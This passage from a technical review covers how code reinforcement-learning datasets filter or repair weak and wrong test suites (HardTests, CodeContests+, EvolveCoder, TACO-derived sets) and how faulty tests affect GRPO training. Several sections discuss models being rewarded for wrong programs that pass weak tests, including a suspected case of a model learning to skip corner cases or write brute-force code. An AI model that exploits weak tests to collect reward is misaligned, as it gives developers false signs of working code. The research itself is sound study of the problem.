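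In the later version, all the reference solutions were wrong for 6.62% of the 32,500 problems. For another 5.85%, no outputs passed the agreement rule, and for 3.72% the pipeline produced no valid inputs. Far more problems, 14,600 or 31% of the collection, dropped out before the pipeline started.

He, Choi and colleagues also tried writing tests for problems that have no reference solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a brute-force solution, which is often easier to write than a fast one. This program supplied the expected outputs for ten small, awkward inputs. An eleventh test used the largest allowed input, and any program that printed something within the time limit passed it.

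On 165 AtCoder problems with 50 solutions each, these tests had a false positive rate of 17.67%, apparently the share of wrong programs that passed. The comparison method, from the AceCoder project, had a rate of 32.49%. It uses a model to write complete tests and discards those that a model-written solution fails. Both methods rejected 2% to 3% of correct programs. The experiment suggests that a weak test suite may be repairable even without a reference solution, although a brute-force program can't supply outputs for large inputs.

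### CodeContests+ and its 1.72 million submissions

CodeContests+ (Wang et al.) replaced all the tests in CodeContests. It first removed broken or unsuitable problems, such as interactive ones, which left 11,690 of 13,610. For each problem, one language model agent wrote a generator and about 20 commands to produce inputs of different sizes and kinds. A second agent wrote a validator. When the validator rejected an input, it reported the broken constraint, and the first agent revised the generator until every input passed. This feedback is the main difference from HardTestGen, which discards invalid inputs without revising the generator.

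Running the same command with a new random seed produces a new test, so users can make as many as they need. Wang and colleagues released versions with averages of 25, 44, 62, 80 and 98 tests per problem.

A third agent wrote a special judge for each problem with several right answers. For example, a task that asks for an order in which to complete *n* jobs can have up to *n*! right answers, too many to store. For the other problems, the agent chose one of several standard judges, such as one that tolerates small rounding errors.

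Wang and colleagues then compared the old and new tests on the 1.72 million human submissions, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones per problem. This took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores. They counted the problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones. CodeContests+ had nearly twice as many of these problems as CodeContests when both had about 100 tests per problem. The version of CodeContests+ with 25 tests per problem still had over 80% more than CodeContests.

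Most of this gain came from accepting correct programs. CodeContests+ made many unusable problems usable. In Zhou and colleagues' later comparison, it rejected far fewer correct programs than CodeContests but accepted slightly more wrong ones.

The validators can also miss constraints. Wang and colleagues run them on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which catches validators that reject valid inputs. They acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find validators that miss a constraint. For example, one validator printed in their paper is for a problem that gives a map of countries drawn as polygons, which must not overlap. It checks only whether a corner of one country lies inside another or whether borders cross, so it would accept two countries with identical borders.

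Later projects that used CodeContests+ found further flaws in it. *CodeHacker* (2026) retested 2,000 of its problems, half of which needed a special judge, and had to refine both the validators and the judges to avoid false verdicts. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found many of the tests too similar to one another, which limited what a model could learn from them.

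*CodeContests-O* addresses the shortage of good tests by using known solutions to improve its test generator. It runs solutions labelled correct or incorrect on the first round of tests, then a language model identifies why any of them got the wrong verdict and revises the generator. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* also uses model-written generators, with separate methods for edge cases, small inputs, large inputs and inputs similar to the samples.

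### EvolveCoder's tests against model-written programs

For EvolveCoder, Ruan and colleagues based new tests on mistakes that models had made. They collected 75,084 problems and kept 30,437 after removing near-duplicates. They used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite the problems into versions meant to be harder, so the original reference solutions may no longer solve them.

Each of three rounds used two methods to add tests. In the first, the test-writing model received five of the 64 sampled solutions: the two that had passed the most tests and three with very different patterns of passes and failures. The model then wrote tests for cases that the existing suite didn't cover. In the second, it received five solutions with nearly identical results and was asked to write tests that at least one would pass and at least one would fail. Tests from the second method survived the later filtering more often.

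The average share of sampled solutions that passed every test (pass@1) fell from 43.80% to 31.22% over the three rounds, so the new tests rejected many programs that the old ones had accepted. Some of those programs may have been correct, because a test with a wrong expected output can reject a correct program. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower pass rate alone doesn't prove that tests are better, and that they can't guarantee the tests are correct.

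The main protection against wrong expected outputs is the 10% rule described earlier, which deletes any test that fewer than seven of the 64 solutions pass. This rule works poorly on the hardest problems. If only five solutions are right, it deletes every test that only those five pass, so the suite can't separate them from the wrong solutions. The rule also keeps a test with a wrong expected output if at least seven solutions make the same mistake.

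To see whether the later rounds helped, Ruan and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B separately on the data from each round:

| Training data | Problems | Tests per problem | LiveCodeBench score | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| Initial tests | 18,803 | 10.76 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| After round 1 | 20,867 | 20.87 | 57.2 | 47.2 |
| After round 2 | 21,412 | 28.39 | 59.6 | 48.5 |
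| After round 3 | 21,642 | 35.04 | 59.7 | 49.0 |

Training on the initial tests raised the average by 1.8 points, and the three later rounds added another 2.4. The number of problems also grew, so the tests may not explain the whole gain. But round 1 added 2,064 problems and only 0.6 points, while round 2 added 545 problems and 1.3 points, which suggests that the additional problems weren't the main cause. The differences between neighbouring rounds are small enough that repeating the training runs could change which round scores higher.

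### Repair compared with removal

The four datasets use known or likely wrong programs in different ways, and only EvolveCoder relies on a language model for the expected outputs.

| Dataset | Source of expected outputs | Role of wrong programs | Problems in the released set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-R1's Codeforces set | One human solution, checked against others | Rank the new tests | 8,760, including those with complete official tests |
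| HardTests | Two human solutions that agree | GPT-4o imagines them and writes inputs to defeat them | 26,600 |
| CodeContests+ | A correct human solution | Measure the finished suites | 11,690 |
| EvolveCoder | A language model | Guide the next round of tests | 21,642 |

Removing a problem takes far less money and computation than repairing its tests. HardTestGen cost an average of $0.23 per problem in GPT-4o fees, or about $7,500 for 32,500 problems. That is modest for a training project, but it doesn't include the computing time for running the reference solutions. EvolveCoder needed 64 solutions for each of 30,437 problems, or nearly two million, from models that reason at length before they answer.

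Large tests also take up storage and running time for as long as they are used. Open-R1's generated tests take up about 110 gigabytes, and Hugging Face distributes them separately from the rest of the dataset. He, Choi and colleagues found the running time manageable for HardTests, which has an average of 39 tests per problem. Checking a program took 5.1 seconds on one processor, partly because they stopped at the first failed test.

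Repair can introduce errors that removal can't, such as invalid inputs, wrong expected outputs and faulty special judges. Measured rates of false rejection differ widely. Zhou and colleagues found that HardTests rejected 25.8% of correct human programs, while He, Choi and colleagues had found only about 7% in their own comparison. The two studies used different problems and submissions, and probably different sandboxes, so it's hard to know how much of the gap comes from the tests. Anyone who adopts a repaired dataset should still rerun the reference check in their own sandbox.

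The main benefit of repairing tests is keeping more problems, especially the hard ones that filters for weak tests tend to remove. EvolveCoder's three additional rounds increased the number of problems that met its own standard by 2,839, or 15%. CodeContests+ nearly doubled the number of problems that met its 90% thresholds.

Repair doesn't work for every problem. HardTestGen failed on almost a fifth of the problems it was used on. When no two human solutions agree, nobody can tell which outputs are right without a more reliable source, so dropping the problem is safer.

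A project can also repair its tests first and then remove the problems that are still faulty. Wang and colleagues publish each problem's acceptance and rejection rates so that users can set their own thresholds, and they selected the problems above 90% on both as a high-quality subset. *PaCoRe* (2026), which trains a model to combine several parallel lines of reasoning, uses a similar sequence. It gathered about 29,000 contest problems and another 14,000 from recent datasets, including DeepCoder's. It then generated new tests with a method inspired by CodeContests+ and checked them against correct solutions and wrong submissions.

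Even the 90% thresholds allow many false rewards on hard problems. By the earlier formula, if a suite barely meets them and the model solves the problem in 5% of its attempts, 68% of the passing programs are wrong.

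## How much data the filters removed

Most projects report how many problems they had before and after filtering, but they apply several rules, so the counts rarely show how many problems any one rule removed. TACO allows the best comparison because many projects start from its 25,443 training problems. These include *COBALT* (2026), which trains models to write code over several turns, and work by Xu and colleagues.

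| Dataset | Problems before | Rules applied | Problems after | Share kept | Effect of one rule isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO-verified | 25,443 | Check of the solutions, details unknown | 12,900 | 51% | No |
| DeepCoder, from TACO-verified | 12,900 | Reference check, at least 5 tests, no duplicates | 7,500 | 58% | No |
| DeepCoder, from SYNTHETIC-1 | about 36,000 | The same | 16,000 | 44% | No |
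| Code-R1, from TACO | about 26,000 | Check of the data in the sandbox | 10,000 | 38% | No |
| Skywork-OR1, from TACO | 25,443 | Intact tests, reference check, no duplicates | 11,000 | 43% | No |
| Skywork-OR1, for the 7B model | 13,700 | Solved sometimes, but not always, in 8 rollouts | about 6,600 | 48% | Yes |
| Skywork-OR1, for the 32B model | 13,700 | The same | about 5,200 | 38% | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron | not published | Several rules on tests, then solved by DeepSeek-R1 at least once in 8 attempts | 8,520 | unknown | No |
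| Xu and colleagues, first step | 25,433 | At least 50 tests | 10,605 | 42% | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, second step | 10,605 | At least one submitted solution | 7,918 | 75% | Yes |
| *COBALT* | 25,443 | At least 8 tests, no image links or very short statements, one of 16 solutions passes | 6,103 | 24% | No |
| GURU, first stage | 32,100 | No duplicates, reference check, no very large inputs, possibly a size cap | 23,700 | 74% | Only for duplicates (7.5% removed) |
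| GURU, second stage | 23,700 | Solve rates of two models | 18,100 | 76% | Yes |

He, Liu and colleagues don't say how many TACO problems they started with, so their starting count in the table is the size of the whole training set, which is also the assumption for TACO-verified and *COBALT*. The two counts after He, Liu and colleagues' solve-rate screen are calculated from percentages. The 25,433 in Xu and colleagues' row is probably a misprint for 25,443.

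### Why TACO shrank by different amounts

As a share of the 25,443 training problems, TACO-verified kept 51%, Skywork-OR1 43%, Code-R1 39%, DeepCoder 29% and *COBALT* 24%. These shares don't show which projects filtered more strictly, because the projects also counted different things.

The share of problems Code-R1 kept depends slightly on the starting count. Liu and Zhang write that they filtered "26K" problems, which matches the 26,443 training and test problems in BAAI's *TACO Dataset*. They kept 38% of that total.

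Many problems fail a reference check because they have no reference solution. Xu and colleagues found no submitted solutions for 2,687 of the 10,605 problems with at least 50 tests, or about a quarter. If that rate held across TACO, about 6,400 training problems would have no solution, which would account for roughly half of the 12,500 problems missing from TACO-verified. The rate could be different for problems with fewer tests.

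Wrong solutions probably explain much less of the loss. HardTests, by He, Choi and colleagues, took some of its problems from TACO, and all the supplied solutions were wrong for only 6.62% of its problems. Most of the remaining losses probably come from faulty tests, conversion errors, time limits and duplicates.

Deduplication matters because TACO's sources overlap. He, Liu and colleagues found many coding problems that differed only slightly in their instructions, and removed them by comparing embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning). This step could explain why Skywork-OR1 has about 1,900 fewer TACO problems than TACO-verified, even if the two reference checks were equally strict. Differences between the projects' sandboxes could also have contributed.

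*COBALT* kept the fewest problems, 6,103, despite a fairly lenient reference check. Its pipeline picked 16 solutions at random for each problem and kept the problem if any of them passed every test. The minimum of eight tests doesn't fully explain the low number. By Xu and colleagues' count, at least 10,605 problems meet it, and subtracting the 2,687 without solutions leaves at least 7,918. At least 1,800 problems with enough tests and at least one solution must have failed another rule. Some had statements under 100 characters or links to images. In others, all the chosen solutions failed, perhaps because *COBALT* first converted every problem to a format in which programs read from standard input and print the answer, which can break a solution written as a function.

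The 50-test minimum removed 14,828 problems, or 58% of TACO. It is the only minimum in the table whose separate effect is known. The figure is little help in estimating the effect of DeepCoder's minimum of five, which a problem with 20 tests would easily meet.

### What DeepCoder's counts can show

Luo and colleagues kept 7,500 of the 12,900 problems in TACO-verified. They required at least five tests per problem, reran the official solutions, and removed duplicates across their three sources, so the removal of the other 5,400 can't be attributed to the test minimum alone.

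GURU gives a rough limit on how much of the removed data duplicates could account for. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* combines all of TACO-verified, the SYNTHETIC-1 and LiveCodeBench problems from DeepCoder, and about 2,000 LeetCode problems. The researchers removed any problem whose whole text appeared inside another problem's text, which eliminated about 2,400 coding problems, or 7.5%.

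If Luo and colleagues identified duplicates the way GURU's researchers did, duplicates would explain at most 2,400 of the 5,400 missing problems, and the minimum and the reference check together would have removed at least 3,000. But Luo and colleagues don't describe their method, and a looser one would have found more duplicates. GURU's researchers chose a conservative method because similarity measures tended to match different problems that shared a template.

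DeepCoder probably also contains more than 7,500 problems from TACO. SYNTHETIC-1 draws on TACO too, so the same problem could come from both SYNTHETIC-1 and TACO-verified. If Luo and colleagues deleted the TACO-verified copy, the problem stayed in the training set but wasn't counted in the 7,500. DeepCoder's 29% is therefore a minimum.

DeepCoder's 16,000 problems from SYNTHETIC-1 are about 44% of the original coding problems. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1* (2025) announcement explains that the company began with about 36,000 problems, mostly in Python, and used language models to rewrite them for JavaScript, Rust and C++. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) gives a total of 144,000, which would lower the share to 11%, but 36,000 is the fairer starting point because DeepCoder's local sandbox runs Python.

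Luo and colleagues may have filtered fewer problems than even that number, since they call their SYNTHETIC-1 problems "verified". Prime Intellect had evidently removed some problems too, because the training sets of APPS, CodeContests and TACO together have about 43,800, before adding any from Codeforces. The announcement doesn't say what the company left out.

GURU's first-stage cut from 32,100 to 23,700 problems is also hard to interpret, because much of it may have had nothing to do with quality. After deduplication, about 6,000 more problems were removed. Some failed the reference check or had inputs over 1 megabyte, but the researchers also sampled at random to cap large subsets at about 10,000 problems. Two subsets of 10,000 plus the 2,900 problems from the smaller sources would make 22,900, close to the actual 23,700.

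### The final training sets

DeepCoder's final set of about 24,000 problems includes 600 from LiveCodeBench, along with problems from SYNTHETIC-1 and TACO-verified. Skywork-OR1 has 13,700 problems before its solve-rate screen, with 11,000 from TACO and 2,700 from LeetCode.

Chen and colleagues kept 8,520 problems for AceReason-Nemotron after what they call aggressive filtering. They don't report how many they collected, so the fraction removed is unknown. Their set is smaller than DeepCoder's, but that could be because they started with fewer problems or because they filtered more strictly.

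### Screening by solve rate

After checking the tests, several projects also removed problems based on how often a model solved them, mainly to avoid using compute on groups of responses that give GRPO no training signal.

For Skywork-OR1, He, Liu and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per coding problem from each model they planned to train, with up to 32,000 tokens per rollout. They dropped the problems that the model solved every time or not at all:

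| Starting model | Never solved | Always solved | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28% | 24% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.1% | 45.4% | 37.6% |

The screen removed about 7,100 of the 13,700 problems for the 7B model and 8,500 for the 32B model. It removed more for the larger model because nearly half of the problems were too easy for it. He, Liu and colleagues also began each later training stage by dropping any problem that the model had solved every time in the previous stage.

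Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than the two they were training, and gave it eight attempts at each problem. They dropped the problems it failed every time but kept those it always solved, since these may still be difficult for a 7B model. The number of failures also served as a difficulty score from 0 to 8. In the first stage of training on code, the 7B model trained on problems with scores up to 5 and the 14B model on problems with scores up to 7. Both used the full set in the second stage, with the easier problems removed as training went on.

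GURU's screen gives two models 16 attempts each at every problem. It removes a problem if Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves it at least 15 times, if a stronger 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never solves it, or if the weaker model solves it more often than the stronger one. Together, these rules removed 23.6% of the remaining coding problems.

### Why "never solved" can mean broken or hard

The solve rate is 0 both when a test has a wrong expected output that no sensible program would print and when the problem is sound but too hard for the model.

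A model can also fail every attempt at a sound problem by chance. If it solves the problem in 5% of its attempts, it has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row and a 44% chance of failing 16 times. Suppose that 10% of a dataset's problems are broken and the model solves another 20% at this 5% rate. After eight rollouts, broken problems would make up only 43% of those never solved. After 64 rollouts, they would make up 93%, because the model would have solved nearly all the hard problems at least once. More rollouts wouldn't distinguish broken problems from sound ones that the model can never solve.

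Skywork-OR1's 32B model failed to solve 17.1% of the problems, compared with 28% for the 7B model. The 32B model therefore passed the tests for at least 39% of the problems that the 7B model never solved. This shows that those tests could be passed, although some of the passing programs may have been wrong.

For the same reason, eight failures by DeepSeek-R1 are stronger evidence of a faulty problem than eight failures by a 7B model. Chen and colleagues inspected some of the mathematics questions that DeepSeek-R1 never solved and often found ambiguous wording or scanning errors. They don't report a similar inspection for code, so their screen may have removed some sound problems that were very hard.

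The best measurement comes from a different kind of programming task, in which a model repairs a real code repository after reading a report of the fault. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, which uses this kind of task. They had two families of language models look for tests that would reject a correct repair. When the models flagged a problem, it counted as confirmed only if they wrote an alternative repair that followed the report and the tests rejected it.

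In a sample of 512 tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model failed 77 in all eight attempts. Of those 77, 74% had a test that rejected correct repairs, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. Many of these tests depended on details the report never mentioned, such as the exact wording of a warning. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the report, the model solved the repaired tasks an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. One task went from zero successes to seven after they added a single sentence.

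The 74% probably doesn't apply to contest problems, whose statements normally specify what a correct program must print. But the audit confirms that a solve rate of 0 is a poor measure of difficulty. Dropping the never-solved tasks would have removed 40% of the tasks with this fault, but only 4% of the groups on faulty tasks that gave GRPO something to learn from, because the rest came from tasks that the model sometimes solved.

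The equivalent among contest problems is a problem that has several right answers but only one stored answer. If a model solves such a problem 60% of the time and prints the stored answer in half of those cases, its measured solve rate is 30%. A screen with eight rollouts then has a 94% chance of keeping the problem.

### How weak tests pass the screen

Weak tests raise the measured solve rate because some wrong programs count as solutions. If a fraction *p* of rollouts is right and the tests accept a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, the measured rate is

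$$q = p + (1-p)f$$

assuming that every right program passes. With eight independent rollouts, the screen keeps the problem with probability

$$1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8$$

The table applies this to a hard problem that the model really solves 5% of the time.

| Wrong programs that pass | Measured solve rate | Chance of surviving the screen | Passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 34% | 0% |
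| 10% | 14.5% | 71% | 66% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 99% | 90% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 55% | 94% |
| 99% | 99.05% | 7% | 95% |

The screen would drop this problem two times out of three if its tests were perfect, but would almost always keep it if they accepted half of all wrong programs. Among hard problems, the screen is therefore most likely to keep those with moderately weak tests, and it reliably removes only those whose tests accept nearly everything.

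The screen removes problems with weak tests more often when the problems are easier. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time and the tests accept 90% of wrong programs, the measured pass rate is 96%, and all eight rollouts pass 72% of the time. This calculation treats the rollouts as independent, but a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its rollouts pass or fail together more often. The screen would then remove more problems of every kind, including sound ones.

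Zhang and colleagues found false positives at every solve rate from one success in eight to eight in eight. At each rate, between 19% and 36% of the distinct passing repairs were wrong, so no solve-rate cutoff would have separated tasks with good tests from those with weak ones.

He, Liu and colleagues saw something similar in their mathematics data, where some incomplete questions passed the screen because the model matched the stored answer at least once in 16 attempts. One question asked which number was greater than 0.7 without listing any choices. They suggest that the model had trained on similar examples or that the answers were easy to guess. They then had two language models judge each remaining mathematics problem and removed between 1,000 and 2,000, but they describe no such check for coding problems.

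GURU removes problems that the weaker model solves more often than the stronger one, to try to catch this kind of error. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* attributes many of these cases to wrong stored answers that the weaker model had memorized. The rule also removes some sound problems by chance. If both models have a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the weaker one will solve it more often in 43% of comparisons with 16 attempts each. The rule can also miss problems with weak tests, because the stronger model can still have the higher solve rate when wrong programs from both models pass.

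## What weak and incorrect tests do to training

Filtering removes training data, so it is worthwhile only if the discarded problems, with their faulty tests, would have done more harm than good. Few projects have tested this. Most filtered their data, trained a model on it and reported a higher score, but the score might have risen just as much without filtering.

### Adding faulty problems to a filtered set

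Chen and colleagues introduced both kinds of fault by adding problems to the AceReason-Nemotron training data. To produce false negatives, they added problems whose tests they couldn't verify or whose official solutions failed the tests. Accuracy on the evaluation problems then plateaued at a lower level. They suggest that the model stopped using some correct algorithms because faulty tests rejected them, and then couldn't solve evaluation problems that needed those algorithms.

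Another possible explanation is that the model learned nothing from many of the added problems, because no program could pass their tests. If a third of the problems in a run are like this, the model learns from at most two thirds of each batch, and slow progress can look like a plateau. Adding the same number of sound problems that were far too hard for the model would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

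To produce false positives, Chen and colleagues added problems with weak tests. Their main example was DeepCoder's training set, whose tests accept some programs that fail the official tests. After they mixed in unfiltered data from such sources, accuracy on the evaluation problems dropped suddenly midway through training. They suspect the model had learned to ignore corner cases or write brute-force programs, which the evaluation's stronger tests rejected.

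This is the most direct evidence that weak tests can ruin a training run, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many of DeepCoder's problems had tests that accepted a wrong program, how many problems they added, or whether the drop happened again in a second run. The added problems also differed from the original ones in source and probably in difficulty. AceReason-Nemotron's own data excludes problems with several right answers and problems that DeepSeek-R1 never solved, but unfiltered data can contain both. The run meant to show the effect of false positives may therefore have had many false negatives too.

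### Gains in projects that filtered their data

DeepCoder's results show that training on its tests doesn't always collapse. Luo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and raised its LiveCodeBench score from 53.0% to 60.6%. About a third of that gain came from letting the trained model write up to 64,000 tokens per answer instead of 32,000, the highest limit used in training. At 32,000 tokens it scored 57.9%, while the starting model scored 53.0% at either limit.

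AceReason-Nemotron's 14B model started from the same model as DeepCoder and scored 61.1% with a 32,000-token limit, but most of its gain came from training on mathematics. It had reached 58.6% before it trained on any code, and training on Chen and colleagues' carefully filtered problems added 2.5 points. DeepCoder's training on code added 4.9 points at the same limit. This comparison gives no sign that DeepCoder's weaker tests held it back much, but it doesn't show that DeepCoder's data was better, because a model that starts higher has less room to improve.

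The training algorithm may also affect whether a run collapses. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the average reward eventually collapsed with standard GRPO but remained stable with a modified version that borrows several changes from DAPO, such as a looser cap on how much one update can raise a token's probability. A sudden drop like the one in Chen and colleagues' experiment could therefore depend on the algorithm as well as the tests. Luo and colleagues also report, without measurements, that flawed or missing tests in popular datasets often produced misleading rewards in their early experiments and ultimately destabilized training.

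For Code-R1, Liu and Zhang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on two sets of checked problems:

| Model | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.0 | 80.5 | 66.7 | 57.1 |
| After 2,000 LeetCode problems | 28.6 | 84.8 | 70.1 | 61.2 |
| After those and 10,000 from TACO | 29.7 | 83.5 | 74.3 | 62.5 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 23.8 | 65.9 | 29.9 | 39.9 |

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short Python tasks with many extra tests. The first 2,000 training problems gave most of the gain, and adding 10,000 more raised the average by only 1.3 points. Liu and Zhang didn't train on the unfiltered TACO problems, so the table doesn't show what their filter contributed.

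Liu and Zhang compare their models with Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, whose training data included unfiltered problems from APPS, CodeContests, TACO and Codeforces. They think Code-R1 did better with less data because they had validated their data and sandbox. But Eurus-2 started from a model specialized in mathematics, and they don't give that model's scores, so the 22.6-point gap in the averages could have existed before either project began training.

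He, Liu and colleagues also got poor results from unfiltered data mixtures in pilot runs for Skywork-OR1. Such mixtures can contain duplicates and problems that are too easy or too hard, as well as faulty tests, so the results don't show which filter mattered.

### Training on the same problems with better tests

A fairer experiment keeps the problems the same and changes only the tests. He, Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice with GRPO on about 5,000 of the problems that HardTests shares with TACO, once with each dataset's tests. Both runs used the same settings and the all-or-nothing reward. The table gives scores on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, where pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

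| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 38.5% | 52.0% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 51.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 57.9% | 64.8% |

Training with TACO's tests made the model slightly less likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. Training with HardTests improved the model on every measure, and its advantage over TACO grew from 2.5 points at pass@1 to 7.6 points at pass@10. With 105 problems, the 2.5-point gap amounts to fewer than three problems and the 7.6-point gap to eight. He, Choi and colleagues compared the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps of each run, so the result is weak evidence about longer training.

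The experiment also can't separate the effects of weak and incorrect tests. HardTests catches more of the slow programs that models write, and in He, Choi and colleagues' measurements it rejects fewer correct programs than TACO does. Either difference could explain the better result.

*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison with four versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Its system uses model-written validators and test generators, much like CodeContests+. It keeps only the tests that catch wrong programs written by models of different sizes, plus some of the longest and shortest inputs, which leaves about 20 tests per problem.

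They used TACO-verified, the source of DeepCoder's TACO problems. Its original tests caught 89.3% of the wrong programs that Ye and colleagues had generated, while the best reduced suites caught 94.7%. This halved the share of wrong programs that pass, from 10.7% to 5.3%. The next table gives each model's average score across LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

| Starting model | Before training | With TACO's tests | With Themis tests |
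|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

The paper prints an average of 56.7 for the first model with Themis tests, but the three scores it lists average 53.9. Better tests helped all four models, by between 0.8 and 1.8 points. The two base models gained much more, about 12 points, from training with TACO's original tests. But for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, better tests raised the gain from training from 0.7 points to 2.2. The two training sets may not contain exactly the same problems, because Themis couldn't produce tests for every problem.

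Ye and colleagues also counted the tests in TACO-verified, and their figures help to explain why DeepCoder dropped 5,400 problems from this source. Of the 12,303 problems they counted, 4,429 had fewer than five tests, including 3,322 with just one. Luo and colleagues required at least five tests for DeepCoder, which would have removed about 4,400 problems, most of those dropped.

In the Themis paper, Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, whose solutions and tests GPT-4o wrote. Nearly every program passed, and the average reward quickly approached 1. Most groups therefore had no learning signal, and the model's LiveCodeBench score barely changed.

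| Training data | LiveCodeBench | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9 | 57.2 |
| KodCode, 10,000 random problems | 16.4 | 56.7 |
| KodCode, without easy problems or those with too few tests | 17.5 | 57.7 |
| The filtered KodCode problems with Themis tests | 19.4 | 58.8 |
| TACO, original tests | 18.7 | 57.9 |
| TACO, Themis tests | 20.1 | 59.4 |

Ye and colleagues attribute the high rewards on KodCode to false positives, but easy problems would also produce high rewards, and Luo and colleagues had found KodCode too easy for their model. The filtered version removed both easy problems and problems with few tests, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. The better evidence that tests matter is the 1.1-point rise in the average score when Ye and colleagues gave the filtered problems new tests. EvolveCoder's extra rounds of tests had also raised scores.

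### Random errors and repeated errors

Researchers have also added errors to the rewards on purpose, which lets them control the error rate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO should do with such rewards. If tests pass a share *r* of right programs and a share *f* of wrong ones, the average advantage of a right program exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{r-f}{\sigma}$$

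where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards on that problem. As long as *r* is larger than *f*, right programs become more common, and errors only slow this down. If *r* and *f* are equal, the rewards carry no information. If *f* is larger, training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python tasks with artificial errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, notes that the same factor appears in methods that correct GRPO for noise.

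The public datasets are far from the point where learning reverses. Zhou and colleagues' error rates for human-written programs give an *r* − *f* of 0.62 for TACO and HardTests, 0.46 for CodeContests and 0.82 for AutoCode. If the test errors were random, the theory would predict slower training on all four datasets but the same final accuracy.

False negatives slow the last stage of training more than false positives do. In Rad and colleagues' equations, if the tests never reject a correct program, the share of wrong programs eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is the number of training steps. If the tests reject some correct programs, the share falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, so reducing it to a hundredth takes about 100 times as many steps rather than ten times. This slowdown might have contributed to the plateau that Chen and colleagues saw, though the errors in their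 study weren't random.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how random errors in test results affect the training of Qwen3 8B. They trained it on the 374 training problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each, and rewarded the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, they picked groups of rollouts at random each time and inverted every test result in those groups, so passes became fails and fails became passes.

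The average score without errors was 0.890. It stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups inverted, was two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. Results varied considerably between runs, so the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

Inverting a group reverses all its advantages. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is 1 − 2*p* times the correct one, so at 20% it still points in the right direction and is 60% as large. Other kinds of error did more damage at the same rate. Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.900 without errors. With 10% errors, the best score was 0.891 when they inverted whole groups, 0.864 when they inverted all the results for single rollouts, and 0.854 when they inverted individual test results.

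Inverting one test for every rollout in a group, which resembles a wrong expected output, lowered the best score only to 0.893. But this experiment used a partial reward, so the result is hard to apply to projects with an all-or-nothing rule.

In all these experiments, the errors vary each time the model encounters a problem, whereas a real test suite makes the same error every time. If a problem's tests contain only positive numbers, the largest-number program that starts at 0 passes in every group, so further training can't average out the error. For that program *f* is 1, and GRPO rewards it the same as the correct one. In Rad and colleagues' theory, when GRPO rewards several kinds of answer equally, the kind that was most common at the start displaces the others. A model that initially writes the faulty program more often than the correct one could therefore end up writing it almost every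 time.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of these repeated errors by training with real tests. In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems. Five runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and five used only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per problem. Zhang set the main comparison and the largest acceptable difference, 1.5 points, before training.

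After 400 steps, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher on unseen problems than those trained with the original tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Both groups improved by 2 to 3 points on unseen MBPP problems. The difference was also below 1.5 points for two other small models, from the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama families.

Weak tests rewarded many wrong programs in this experiment. About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, and this share didn't grow during training. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, all those that passed failed the extra ones. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, so Zhang concludes that the rewards mainly selected existing errors and did not teach the models to exploit the tests.

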